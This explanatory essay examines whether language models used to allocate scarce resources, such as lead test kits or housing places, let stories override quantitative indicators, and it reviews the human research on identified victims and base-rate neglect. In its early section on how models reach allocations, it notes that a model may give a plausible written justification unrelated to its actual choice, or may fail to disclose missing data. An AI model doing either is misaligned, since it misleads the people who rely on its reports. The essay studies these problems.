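# Narrative against quantitative evidence in language-model allocation and triage decisions

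## What the claim is and what would count as an error

Public agencies and charities often have too few resources to meet everyone's needs. Allocation is the division of a limited resource, such as test kits or aid money, among people or places. Triage is the ordering of cases by urgency or need when staff cannot serve everyone at once. The people making these decisions usually have both measurements, such as a blood test, an income or a count of nights spent outdoors, and narrative, which is a prose description of a person, household or place that may or may not carry information about need. Organisations are now trying out large language models (programs that read and write text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) for this work, and researchers have begun to study what happens when the two kinds of material support different decisions.

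Suppose a city health department has 100 kits left for testing children's blood for lead, and two districts want them. Of the last 1,000 tests in each district, 20 came back elevated in Northfield and 10 in Southgate. But a newspaper has written about a four-year-old in Southgate who stopped talking, the paint flaking off the window sill, and a landlord who would not pick up the phone. Nobody has written about Northfield. An official asks a language model where the kits should go, and the answer is Southgate.

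In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked commercial AI systems to distribute lead test kits across three American cities. They reported the systems "allowing non-empirical narratives about neighborhood conditions to override quantitative vulnerability indicators". This is a stronger claim than saying the answers were poor, because it names a cause. Other researchers have tested models for the identifiable victim effect, a related human tendency to give more to one specific, described victim than to victims described by statistics. Judging either kind of result requires knowing how a model arrives at an allocation and how much a story ought to count.

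### How a model reaches an allocation

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time, using probabilities learned in training. In an allocation task, the input begins with a prompt containing the instructions and sometimes criteria or data. Some systems then search the web and add the pages they retrieve to the input. The "deep research" modes that Afane and colleagues tried can run for up to half an hour and draw on dozens of sources. Many models then write out some reasoning, known as chain-of-thought, before they answer, either because the prompt asks for it or because they were trained to.

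A story can reach the model through the prompt or a retrieved page, and a number can be lost or altered at any step. An investigator can read the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is also output, and a model can produce a plausible justification that had little to do with its choice.

Models also differ in their training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in familiar chat systems, is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and please users. The difference matters when looking for the cause of a pull towards moving stories, which might come from the human writing used to train the base model or from the later training.

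An indicator is a measured value that people use to judge need, such as elevated blood lead results per 1,000 tests. A priority score combines several indicators by a fixed rule to rank people or places. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example from homelessness services, the VI-SPDAT. This is a questionnaire about people's housing history, health and social support, with a rubric that turns the answers into one number. More than a thousand North American communities have used it, though critics accuse it of bias and oversimplification. A priority score is partly a measurement, but it also depends on people's choices of indicators and weights, so a model that departs from the score may only be departing from those choices.

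### Four ways to arrive at Southgate

The official who reads "Southgate" on the screen cannot tell from the word alone what went on. At least four different things could have.

The model may never have found the number. If the prompt asks it to look up testing data, and the search returns the newspaper article but not the health department's table, the model did not choose the story over the number. Relying on the only evidence available is not obviously foolish, though the model should disclose that it didn't find the testing data.

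Alternatively, the model may have found the number but misused it. It may have read a table from six years ago, or compared Southgate's total cases with Northfield's rate even though Southgate has more children. Afane and colleagues report that the systems often cited outdated figures when the same sources held newer ones, which would make a ranking unreliable even if narrative had no influence.

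A third possibility is that the model weighed the indicators differently from the evaluator. Southgate might have three times as many untested children, and a model that gave most weight to finding undetected cases would send the kits there even if the newspaper article were deleted. An evaluator whose priority score depends mostly on the rate of elevated results would mark this as wrong. The evaluator may have the better policy, but the disagreement is about how to weigh the indicators.

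An *override* occurs when a narrative changes the decision against the indicators without adding information that would justify the change. Showing that the narrative changed the decision requires showing that the same model, given the same figures but no article, would have chosen Northfield. Nobody can establish that from a single answer, even if it cites many neighbourhood anecdotes. Showing that the change was unjustified requires a standard for how far a given story should move a decision.

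Separating overrides from other errors matters in practice because a better search tool would fix missing numbers but not overrides. The tool might even make overrides more likely by retrieving more stories.

### How far a story should move a decision

The usual standard is Bayes's rule, from probability theory. Evidence should shift a belief according to how much more likely that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The rule does not include how the evidence makes a reader feel.

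If we generously count the child in the newspaper article as one more test with an elevated result, the estimate for a district with 20 elevated results in 1,000 tests rises from 2.00% to 2.10% (21 in 1,001). Southgate's estimate rises from 1.00% to 1.10%. Southgate would need eleven such children, none of them already in the test data, to pass Northfield.

Even this gives the story too much weight. Blood tests can be used to estimate a district's rate because, roughly speaking, nobody picked the children for their results. A reporter who wants to write about lead poisoning looks for a poisoned child, and publishes because the case is striking. If each district has 5,000 children, then at these rates about 50 in Southgate and 100 in Northfield have elevated lead. A reporter could have found a family almost as easily in either district, so the story is very weak evidence about which has the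 higher rate. If the child's result is already among Southgate's ten, the story should not change the estimate at all.

The article can still be useful. Its ninth paragraph might mention, for example, that a contractor sandblasted an old bridge over Southgate's playground last month, after the department collected its figures. That fact concerns the whole district and could not have been included in the indicator, and it might well justify sending the kits there.

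The second example goes the other way. A priority score puts a household's risk of serious harm over the coming year at 10%. The caseworker's notes mention something that the questionnaire never asked about: a violent former partner has found out the address. Suppose that, among households with this same score, such a fact is ten times likelier in those that will come to harm than in those that will not. Bayes's rule is easiest in odds:

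odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (10/90) × 10 = 100/90

which is a probability of 100/190, or about 53%. Counting heads gives the same result. Of 1,000 households with this score, 100 will come to harm and 900 will not. If the fact is present in half of the 100 and in one in twenty of the 900, that makes 50 households and 45 households, and 50 out of 95 is again about 53%.

This household should now go ahead of another whose score puts it at 40% and whose notes are blank. A model that ranked the two by score alone would be wrong. A story should therefore sometimes outweigh the score, and a test that counts every departure from the score as a failure will mark some good judgements as errors.

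The calculation can go wrong in two ways. If the questionnaire did ask about domestic violence, the 10% already reflects the answer, and raising the risk again counts it twice. The notes may also be unreliable. If they wrongly report a dangerous ex-partner in one in ten of the households that have none, then 55 of the 100 households that will come to harm have such a note, and so do about 130 of the other 900. The risk falls from 53% to about 30%, and the household again ranks below the one at 40%.

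This example depends entirely on the assumed figure of "ten times likelier". Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for most facts in case notes, so people have to guess, and psychologists have argued for seventy years over whether they should be allowed to.

### Fixed rules against expert judgement

The argument goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Statistical prediction feeds recorded facts into a fixed formula or table. Clinical prediction, in Meehl's sense, relies on an expert's informal judgment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviews 136 studies that compared the two on medical outcomes and human behaviour. The formula did clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts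 did better in 8.

In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. A 1943 study, for example, compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus an interviewer's notes, further test scores and an eight-page form about the student's hobbies and home life, and they then interviewed the student themselves. Even so, their predictions were only as accurate as the equation's for women, and less accurate for men.

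Grove and Meehl separate the kind of data from the way of combining it, and their complaint is about the combining, so this is not evidence against prose. They point out that a nurse's remark that a patient seems "withdrawn" can go into a formula as a one or a zero. They also cite work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others finding that formulas with equal or even randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well, though in their own review weighted formulas beat plain sums. On this view, a priority score can be worth following even if its weights are not exactly right, because much of its advantage comes from treating like cases alike, which people tend not to do.

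Meehl allowed an exception, now known as the broken leg. A formula gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but then we learn that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Everyone would drop the formula. The caseworker who reads about the violent ex-partner seems to be in the same position.

Grove and Meehl think an expert's reason for overruling a formula is usually not like the cast on someone's leg. Anyone can check that the cast is there, and no one disputes its effect on a trip to the cinema. Neither is true of a parole board's sense that a prisoner is different. (In the household example, these two conditions correspond to the accuracy of the notes and the size of the likelihood ratio.) Grove and Meehl also make an arithmetic argument. The expert and the formula score the same where they agree, so if experts were right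 more often than wrong when they overruled the formula, they would beat it overall, and the 136 studies show that they do not.

They admit a gap in the argument. An expert who departs from the formula may be responding to a supposed broken leg, but may also be weighting the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. The harm from bad weighting could outweigh the benefit of a few excellent exceptions. They advised keeping the exception but setting a high threshold for using it, and they knew of no study that had tested the question. Anyone who tries to identify overrides in a language model's answers has the same difficulty telling a response to an exceptional fact from bad weighting.

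*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in an American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant and are free to ignore it. The paper estimates how much misconduct before trial (missed court dates and new arrests) would have followed if the algorithm alone had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better with their overrides than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

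The other tenth of judges beat the algorithm, which weakens the case for a blanket rule against exceptions. They seem to have known something useful that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance than their colleagues did to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by vivid events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. This reaction is about the closest courtroom parallel to the Southgate article, though Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on these mechanisms suggestive.

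The best recent reply to Meehl grants nearly all of the evidence. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the formula wins almost by definition, because of how everyone has agreed to keep score. Take all the people who look identical in the recorded data, and let q be the share of them to whom the event happens. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for predicting p when it happens, and S(p, 0) the penalty when it does not. The average penalty for the group is

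q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

and the only fact about these people in that expression is q. If the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is exactly q. Nothing that sets one member of the group apart from another can help, unless somebody records it, and then it becomes one more column of data. Once both sides accept an average as the test, the ideal predictor is a table of rates.

Recht worries about what the average leaves out. Populations change faster than people update the formulas. The method needs outcomes and facts that a machine can read. A family doctor or a trial judge often considers some benefit that isn't in the data, and the person they are deciding about cares more about their own case than about the average.

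That last point has less force for scarce goods than it does for a single patient in a consulting room. A kit that goes to Southgate does not go to Northfield, where there are also individuals, and an average over both districts is one of the few places where the child nobody wrote about counts for anything. The worry about stale and missing data is another matter. World Vision's *In the Race for Achieving Aid Efficiency with AI*, an opinion piece from the aid organisation, lists the children whom automated systems tend to miss: those without birth registration, without a phone in the family, on the move, out of school. It passes on the complaint of mothers that algorithms chose the recipients and gave them no opportunity to explain their situation. For such families the indicator isn't low. It is absent, and a story may be the only evidence that anyone will ever have. (The piece opens with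 a ten-year-old called Alifa, standing in mud outside a shelter. A footnote explains that Alifa is a composite. A system that retrieved the page and entered Alifa as a case would be counting a child who does not exist.)

### The rule of rescue

Some people hold that a story can count as more than evidence, because it presents the decision-maker with a particular person. The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the feeling that we must save an identifiable person from imminent death even when the money would do more good elsewhere. For example, we send out search parties for people trapped by snow without first working out the cost per life saved. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach to highly specialised technologies?*, finds three elements in most definitions: a large benefit to someone at risk of death or serious harm,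 an identifiable beneficiary, and a willingness to give up a good deal elsewhere.

This intuition is hard to override. When Oregon ranked medical services purely by cost-effectiveness, officials had to reorder the list substantially because neither they nor the public could accept ranking tooth capping above removing an inflamed appendix. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should offer, states that it cannot apply the rule of rescue. Charlton argues that it acts in line with the rule anyway when it considers drugs for very rare diseases. For these drugs, it will accept a cost of £100,000 for each year of life in full health, or up to £300,000 if the gain is large, compared with a normal limit of £20,000 to £30,000. Charlton estimates that for each such year gained, other patients, who cannot be identified, lose between 6 and 60.

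Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, tries out what looks like the most promising argument for the rule. It draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one very large one. On this argument, a patient who will die without an expensive drug takes priority over healthy people who would lose a prevention programme, because each healthy person would face only a slightly higher risk.

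But some of those healthy people will die without the programme. We don't know who they are, but each will have lost exactly what the patient stood to lose. From the perspective of someone looking back, their complaints are as strong as the patient's, and there are more of them. Verweij concludes that Scanlon's theory supports rescue only if we leave out this later perspective, and finds somewhat better support in the idea that groups have reason to value solidarity. Sympathy alone can't justify rescue, because people feel it more easily for a good-looking mother of two than for an unemployed patient with few friends. McKie and Richardson, whose *The rule of rescue* (2003) sets out the rule's conflict with cost-effectiveness analysis, ask why people "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention" should have a special claim on resources (quoted in *Explaining rule of rescue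 obligations in healthcare allocation*).

Someone who accepts the rule can fairly say that a model makes no error when it favours a named person in mortal danger. But the 100 kits will not rescue the four-year-old in the newspaper, whose family already knows about the lead poisoning. They will go to other children in Southgate, who are as anonymous as the children in Northfield. No version of the rule calls for favouring those children because of a story about someone else.

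### Neediest first or largest gain first

People who have the same facts and haven't been swayed by news coverage can still disagree about whether to put vulnerability or benefit first. Suppose there is one place in long-term housing with support, and two households need it. Household C has a 60% chance of becoming homeless again if it gets only an emergency shelter bed, and 50% if it gets the housing. For household D, the figures are 40% and 15%. A vulnerability-first rule gives the place to C, which is at greater risk, while a benefit-first rule gives it to D, where it cuts the risk by 25 percentage points instead of 10.

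Both rules are defensible. The case for putting the most vulnerable first is that the worst off have the strongest claim, and that a system which passes over people because they are hard to help will abandon them for good. The case for going by expected improvement is that giving C a place that barely changes C's prospects wastes much of its value and may leave D on the street. Pokharel and colleagues note that American homelessness services officially put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often goes by expected improvement. They trace such differences to social and political processes in each field, which the political theorist Jon Elster studied as "local justice". Frontline staff also have discretion in applying the official rule, and earlier work by three of the same researchers found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that stood to gain more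 from intensive help.

International aid does not even have an official rule. *Framing the types of decision-making challenges*, from ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian work, finds no consensus on what the aid is for. It identifies six objectives in the plans that agencies and donors drew up during the 2025 funding crisis and notes that they cannot all take equal priority. Agencies also disagree about what "life saving" means.

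A model that picks household D has therefore made an error only if someone told it to put the most vulnerable first. Without that instruction, an evaluator who compares the model's ranking with a vulnerability score is measuring a difference in policy, and may mistake it for the influence of a narrative. An override occurs when the instruction and figures stay the same, but adding a paragraph about D that contains nothing new about its risk or prospects moves the housing place from C to D.

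## Experiments on people: stories, statistics and identified victims

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that strangers would send many small donations to help a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needed an expensive operation to stay alive until Christmas. He expected few people to care if a state's hospitals declined for lack of a new sales tax, even though slightly more people would die as a result.

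Researchers who test language models for the identifiable victim effect compare the results with the effect in people. Experiments on people support a much more modest description of the effect than the one in *Narrative over Numbers* (2026), which tests 16 models and calls the human effect "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology and behavioral economics".

### What sets the girl apart from the sales tax

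Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, pointed out that the identified and statistical victims in cases like Schelling's differ in at least four ways. We know more about the girl, which makes her more vivid. She will certainly die without help, while the hospital deaths are uncertain. She is the only person in the group at risk, so helping her saves 100% of it. Finally, she is already ill, whereas the tax would prevent future harm.

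They wrote pairs of scenarios that changed one of these features at a time, and asked 127 students and shoppers how important it was to act. Vividness made no difference. One scenario described "a person" who needed a helicopter rescue after a road accident, and the other described a young secretary driving to her parents' house for the weekend. Of the 85 people who rated both, 64 rated them equally, 13 rated the anonymous person higher and 8 rated the secretary higher.

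The share of the group saved did matter. One safety programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular junction, and another would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. People preferred the junction programme by 44 to 13, with 29 undecided. Those who saw the two programmes side by side, and would easily have noticed that both saved 25 lives, also preferred it, by 21 to 3. Jenni and Loewenstein concede that a programme that ends all the deaths in one place may simply sound more effective.

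Their second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, included a case close to the Southgate example. In one version, a hospital administrator can pay for an experimental treatment with a 0.1% chance of saving a child who has acute lead poisoning. In the other, the administrator can pay for lead screening in a community where there is a 0.1% chance that any child will be exposed to a fatal dose. Each participant read one version, and in both the administrator refuses and a child dies. Those who read the hospital version said they would feel more responsible for the child, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect therefore appeared when all four differences were combined, though in feelings of responsibility and not in money. When the differences were tested separately, only the share of the group made much difference, and that result just missed the usual threshold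 for statistical significance. A photograph and life story of a teacher trapped under a collapsed garage did not make people more willing to close a motorway to help the teacher.

If the identified-victim effect comes mainly from the share of a group that is at risk, a bare number can mislead just as a story can. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population causes as many deaths as one that kills a tenth of everyone, but the first has a distinct group of victims that medicine could save in full. Researchers who test a model with "10 elevated results in 1,000" should check whether a different denominator changes its answer before they attribute the answer to the newspaper article.

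Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, left out any description of the victim. In one of their experiments, some participants lost their money by chance, and those who kept theirs could share it with a recipient identified only by number. They gave more when the number had already been drawn than when it was about to be. In another, a letter asked for donations towards a house for a needy family that either "has been selected" or "will be selected". People gave more when the family had already been selected, even though they were never told which family it was. A model that favours "Maria" over "a resident" may therefore be responding to the recipient having already been chosen. To attribute the result to narrative, an experimenter would have to include a named recipient with no story.

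### Rokia and the eleven million

Most later work copies an experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). People on a Pennsylvania campus earned five one-dollar bills for filling in a survey about technology, then opened a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others listed facts: food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi, and over 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. Participants then sealed any donation in an envelope.

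In the first study, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a Texan toddler who received over $700,000 in donations after falling into a well. Participants who hadn't read the lesson gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. Those who had read it gave $1.36 and $1.26, so the lesson narrowed the gap mainly by reducing donations to Rokia.

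Participants might have taken the lesson as a hint that the researchers disapproved of giving to Rokia. In the second study, the researchers therefore told some participants that people give more to individuals, and told the rest that people give less in response to statistics. The wording made no difference among the 99 participants. The third study had 159 participants and no lesson, and some participants saw Rokia's story and the statistics together. They gave an average of $1.43, while those who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.38 and those who saw only the statistics gave $1.14.

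The fourth study was designed to change how people were thinking without mentioning charity. Before opening the letter, 165 people either did five sums, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds, or wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". Rokia received $1.19 after the sums and $2.34 after the questions about feelings. The statistics drew about $1.50 after either task.

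Small and colleagues conclude that a named child evokes sympathy, that deliberate thought weakens this sympathy, and that thought cannot produce sympathy for a statistic. The donations fit this account better than the reported feelings do. In the first study, readers of Rokia's story did not report significantly stronger feelings than readers of the statistics. Feelings correlated more strongly with donations among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

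Besides evoking different amounts of sympathy, the letters give different information about what a gift would do. Rokia's letter says that the reader's gift will change her life for the better, but the other doesn't say what a dollar can do for 11 million Ethiopians. A reader who thinks that $5 might matter to one child but would make no noticeable difference in a famine is estimating, perhaps badly, how much good the money does. Small and colleagues recognised that readers might reason this way and designed the fourth study partly to address it, since doing a few speed calculations should not change anyone's view of what $5 buys.

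A donor who is less moved by Rokia's story after the lesson can keep the money, which reduces the total help. But a health department with a fixed supply of test kits will still hand them all out, so being less moved by a story only changes who gets them.

### One child or eight

Rokia differs from the millions in being identified and also in being alone. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated the two. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a drug costing 1.5 million shekels. The cost was the same for one child as for all eight. The students then stated how much they would give. These are the averages, in shekels:

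| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the children had no reliable effect on gifts to the group. For a single child, only the version with the photograph differed significantly from the version with no details. The average gift fell from 47 to 26 shekels when students learned the child's age, which has no obvious explanation and is probably random variation, since each cell had only about 30 students.

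The top row matters as much as the bottom one. Students offered no more when the same sum would save eight lives instead of one, although neither version had a story to distract them. A model that gave the same answers would be failing to use a relevant figure, and a narrative could not be the cause.

Many people seem insensitive to how much good their money does. In a meta-analysis in *Nature Communications*, Hornsey, Spence and Chapman found that people who see a charity as more effective also give more, with a correlation of 0.42. But when experimenters varied the information about effectiveness, its correlation with giving was only 0.03, which could plausibly be zero. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes the classic 1997 finding that people would rather save 4,500 lives in a tragedy threatening 11,000 than 4,500 in one threatening 250,000. Jenni and Loewenstein's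 junction example shows the same pattern with smaller numbers.

Some psychologists go further and say that compassion falls as the number of victims grows, starting with the second. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) showed Swedish students either one child (Rokia or a nine-year-old boy called Moussa) or both. When 208 students said what they would give, they offered an average of 37.7 kronor to a single child and 26.3 to the pair. When 168 others gave real money, the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5, and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which rules out in advance that two children might receive more. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, also found less help for larger groups. Results vary a good deal between experiments, however, and in some, several people in need received more help than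 one.

Whether people judge cases separately or together may matter more than the number of children. Kogut and Ritov's other 2005 paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, compared people who judged one case alone (separate evaluation) with people who saw both cases together (joint evaluation). A single identified child received more than a group when different people judged each, but people who had to choose between the two preferred the group. On this evidence, a caseworker who scores one file at a time is more likely to favour a single moving case than an official who compares Northfield and Southgate directly. Developers of AI systems make the same choice between separate and joint evaluation when they decide whether to put one case in each prompt or all of them.

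### The replications

In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments on identified victims. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was just 0.05, according to *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024). The effect was most dependable when people saw a photograph of one poor child, like Rokia, who bore little blame for the situation.

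A correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.10. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In Small and colleagues' first study, people who read about Rokia without the lesson gave more on average than everyone else, with a d of about 0.86.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10, an experiment needs about 1,570 people in each of two groups. With 30 in each, a difference reaches significance only when the observed d is above about 0.5. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant result from an experiment of that size overstates it at least fivefold. If journals publish those results and the null ones go unpublished, the average in a meta-analysis will also be too high.

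In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data and found moderate evidence that publication had favoured positive results. After they adjusted for this bias, the correlation fell to 0.002, and the data were about 15 times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. They then repeated the Rokia experiment in a preregistered study of about 1,000 people. Identifying the victim explained an estimated 0.0% of the variation in giving, with an upper bound of about 0.3%. FORRT's atlas entry for *Sympathy and callousness*, part of a public record of replications, lists this as the study's only replication and as a failure.

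Majumder and colleagues also replicated the second study in Kogut and Ritov's paper. In the original, with 112 students, a single identified child drew 53 shekels and an unidentified one drew 36 (d = 0.62). The replication recruited 2,003 Americans online, of whom 464 were in the two matching conditions after exclusions. The unidentified child drew slightly more (d = −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.13).

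These replications rule out effects of the original size, but not quite a d of 0.10, which is just inside the range of both. Someone defending the original studies can also object that Pennsylvania students holding five real dollar bills are not much like Americans answering an online questionnaire, and that people may have grown tired of charity photographs since. Kogut and Ritov had narrowed their claim in *One of us*, where they found extra willingness to help a single identified person only when participants saw that person as one of their own group. Majumder and colleagues added such a condition and found that people favoured their own group in general, but found no special treatment for a single identified member of it.

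The effect does not appear reliably elsewhere either, which weakens the objection about online samples. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues lists the identifiable victim effect among the claims that failed in field experiments. *The elusive power of the individual victim* describes experiments that found no difference in donations, volunteering or policy support between appeals showing one victim and appeals showing many.

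The results in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* may explain why the effect feels so obvious to fundraisers. Pictures and stories of a child repeatedly made participants more emotional, but not more willing to give. In one experiment, a letter from parents to a child with cancer moved readers more than a description of a hospital's work but led to smaller offers. Offers did rise with "unit asking", in which the fundraiser first asks how much the reader would give to help one child, then how much to help the whole group.

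*What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, which combines 21 systematic reviews covering 1,339 studies, still lists emphasizing individual beneficiaries among its best-supported advice. But a review of reviews carries over any selection bias in the original publications, and including more of them does not remove it. The large preregistered experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that the identified-victim effect is between zero and very small.

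### When a description displaces a base rate

Donation experiments are also limited as a guide to error because there is no correct amount to give Rokia. Psychologists who study judgment ask questions that have correct answers, or at least answers that should change in a known direction. One error they study is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case.

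In a 1973 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals. Some participants were told that the 100 consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. They estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. The average estimate was 55% in the first group and 50% in the second, when the two should have been much further apart. With no sketch to read, people answered 70% and 30%.

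One sketch in the set gave no information about the man's profession. It described "Dick" as 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. Participants in both groups typically put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 50%. They set aside the stated share of engineers, which comes close to an override, although the sketch favoured neither engineering nor law. A test that only counts how often the described case wins could miss this effect.

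In Maya Bar-Hillel's 1980 paper on the subject, the best-known problem concerns a taxi in a hit-and-run accident. In this city, 85% of the taxis are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi was Blue. Using odds as before:

odds after = (15/85) × (80/20) = 60/85

or a probability of about 41%. The most common answer is 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with the city's taxis left out. Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case, and drop what ranks low. A witness saw this taxi, whereas the 85% describes taxis in general. When the problem says instead that Green taxis cause 85% of the accidents, people give the figure more weight, because it now seems to say something about the drivers.

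On this account, a witness can have more influence than a table by seeming more relevant, even without being vivid. An indicator's wording could then affect its influence. "Southgate: 1.0%" might look like background, while "of every 100 children tested on streets like this one, one had elevated lead" might look like evidence about the child in the article.

The evidence for base-rate neglect is also contested. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that the standard demonstrations mostly use rare events, that Jonathan Koehler disputed in 1996 how general the error is, and that other experiments show people keeping their starting estimates too long. Shavit also describes a second error, forgetting how common the clue is. A sign that is common everywhere can look predictive just because it often accompanies the outcome. For example, flaking paint and an unreachable landlord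 may be as typical of neighbouring homes as they are of poisoned children's homes.

Irrelevant details can also lead people to give less weight to useful evidence. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley called this the dilution effect in 1981. They gave some people a fact that helped predict someone's behaviour, and gave others the same fact along with irrelevant details. The second group made less extreme predictions. For example, when social-work students judged how likely a client was to abuse a child, they gave less weight to worrying facts if they were also told trivial ones about the client's life.

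In triage, a description could therefore hurt a household's chances of getting help, which is the opposite of the usual fear. Suppose a household's score puts its risk at 70%, and its file also mentions that the father follows a football team and the kitchen is yellow. A reader who lets these details lower their estimate of the risk may rank the household below another with a score of 60% and an empty notes field.

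### One case against many

The closest human parallel to the newspaper article about Southgate is a 1980 study by Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett. Participants read a magazine-style account of a woman who had lived a somewhat disordered life on welfare for many years. Some also read figures showing that her long stay on welfare was typical, while others read that it was highly unusual and that the average stay for people her age was about two years. Both groups judged welfare recipients more harshly than people who had not read the account, and which figures they saw made little difference. A second experiment, which used a filmed interview with either a humane or a brutal prison guard, gave similar results.

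The experimenters told participants that the case might be unrepresentative, so the finding suggests that a warning label such as "this family's experience may not be typical" would not reliably stop a reader from generalising. However, the finding concerns attitudes to a group, not decisions about resources.

Research gives little support to the natural explanation that stories influence people because they are vivid. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in 1982 and found that colourful language, photographs and video mostly did not make messages more persuasive. The main exception was that a single case history often had more influence than statistics. But case histories differ from statistics in many ways besides vividness. They have a sequence of causes, are easier to understand and may seem more relevant. Jenni and Loewenstein cited the review when their descriptions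 of a secretary and a trapped teacher did not move participants.

In 2020, Traci Freling and colleagues pooled experiments on anecdotes and statistics and found that which had more influence depended on how emotionally involved people were. Anecdotes had more influence when the issue concerned health, a severe threat or the participants themselves, while statistics had more when the stakes were low or the decision affected other people. Public allocation has features of both cases. Lead poisoning is a severe threat to health, but the official who allocates the kits is deciding for other people's children.

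The effect of statistics on beliefs also fades faster than the effect of stories. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann had people judge how favourable a product's reviews were after reading either summary figures or a detailed account of one review. When the participants judged again a day later, without rereading, the effect of the statistics had faded by 73% and the effect of the stories by 32%. The researchers attribute the difference to recall, because a story's distinctive details help people to retrieve it, while one percentage is easily confused with another.

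This can happen even to people who judged the statistics correctly when they first read them. A council member who weighs the lead figures properly on Monday may remember only the four-year-old when voting on Thursday. Printing the table on the ballot paper could help that member more than training in statistics would.

### From people to language models

Graeber and colleagues' explanation does not apply directly to a language model answering a single prompt. The model processes its whole input as it produces the answer, so if it gives the testing table too little weight, memory loss is not the reason. Something like forgetting can occur in systems that summarize long files and then work from the summary. If the summary includes the boy who stopped talking but omits "20 per 1,000", the system makes its decision without that figure.

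Another reason to doubt sympathy as an explanation is that even in the human experiments, which asked participants how they felt, the answers only loosely matched the donations. A model that recommends a $5 donation also gives up nothing of its own, so it doesn't face the conflict between generosity and keeping the money that the Rokia experiments depend on. Teaching a model about the identified-victim effect or giving it arithmetic problems may change its answers, but we can't predict how from the human results.

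The explanations that depend on the wording of a case transfer more easily to models, because a model receives the same words as a person. Rokia's letter still includes the promise that a gift will change her life, 25 out of 25 is still a whole group, and a base rate can still look like background information. A prompt can also present cases one at a time or together. Experimenters can vary each of these features far more cheaply with models than with people, and can run enough trials to detect an effect as small as d = 0.10.

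A model that gives much more to a named victim is not reproducing how people behaved in the largest recent experiments. It might have learned to do so from decades of charity appeals, written by people who believed in the effect, or from the psychology papers themselves. Researchers have reprinted Rokia's paragraph, along with the result they expected it to produce, for some twenty years. A model trained on that literature could match the 2006 donations because its training data described them, which is a good reason to test it with a child who does not appear in the literature.

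## The case study: allocating lead test kits in three cities

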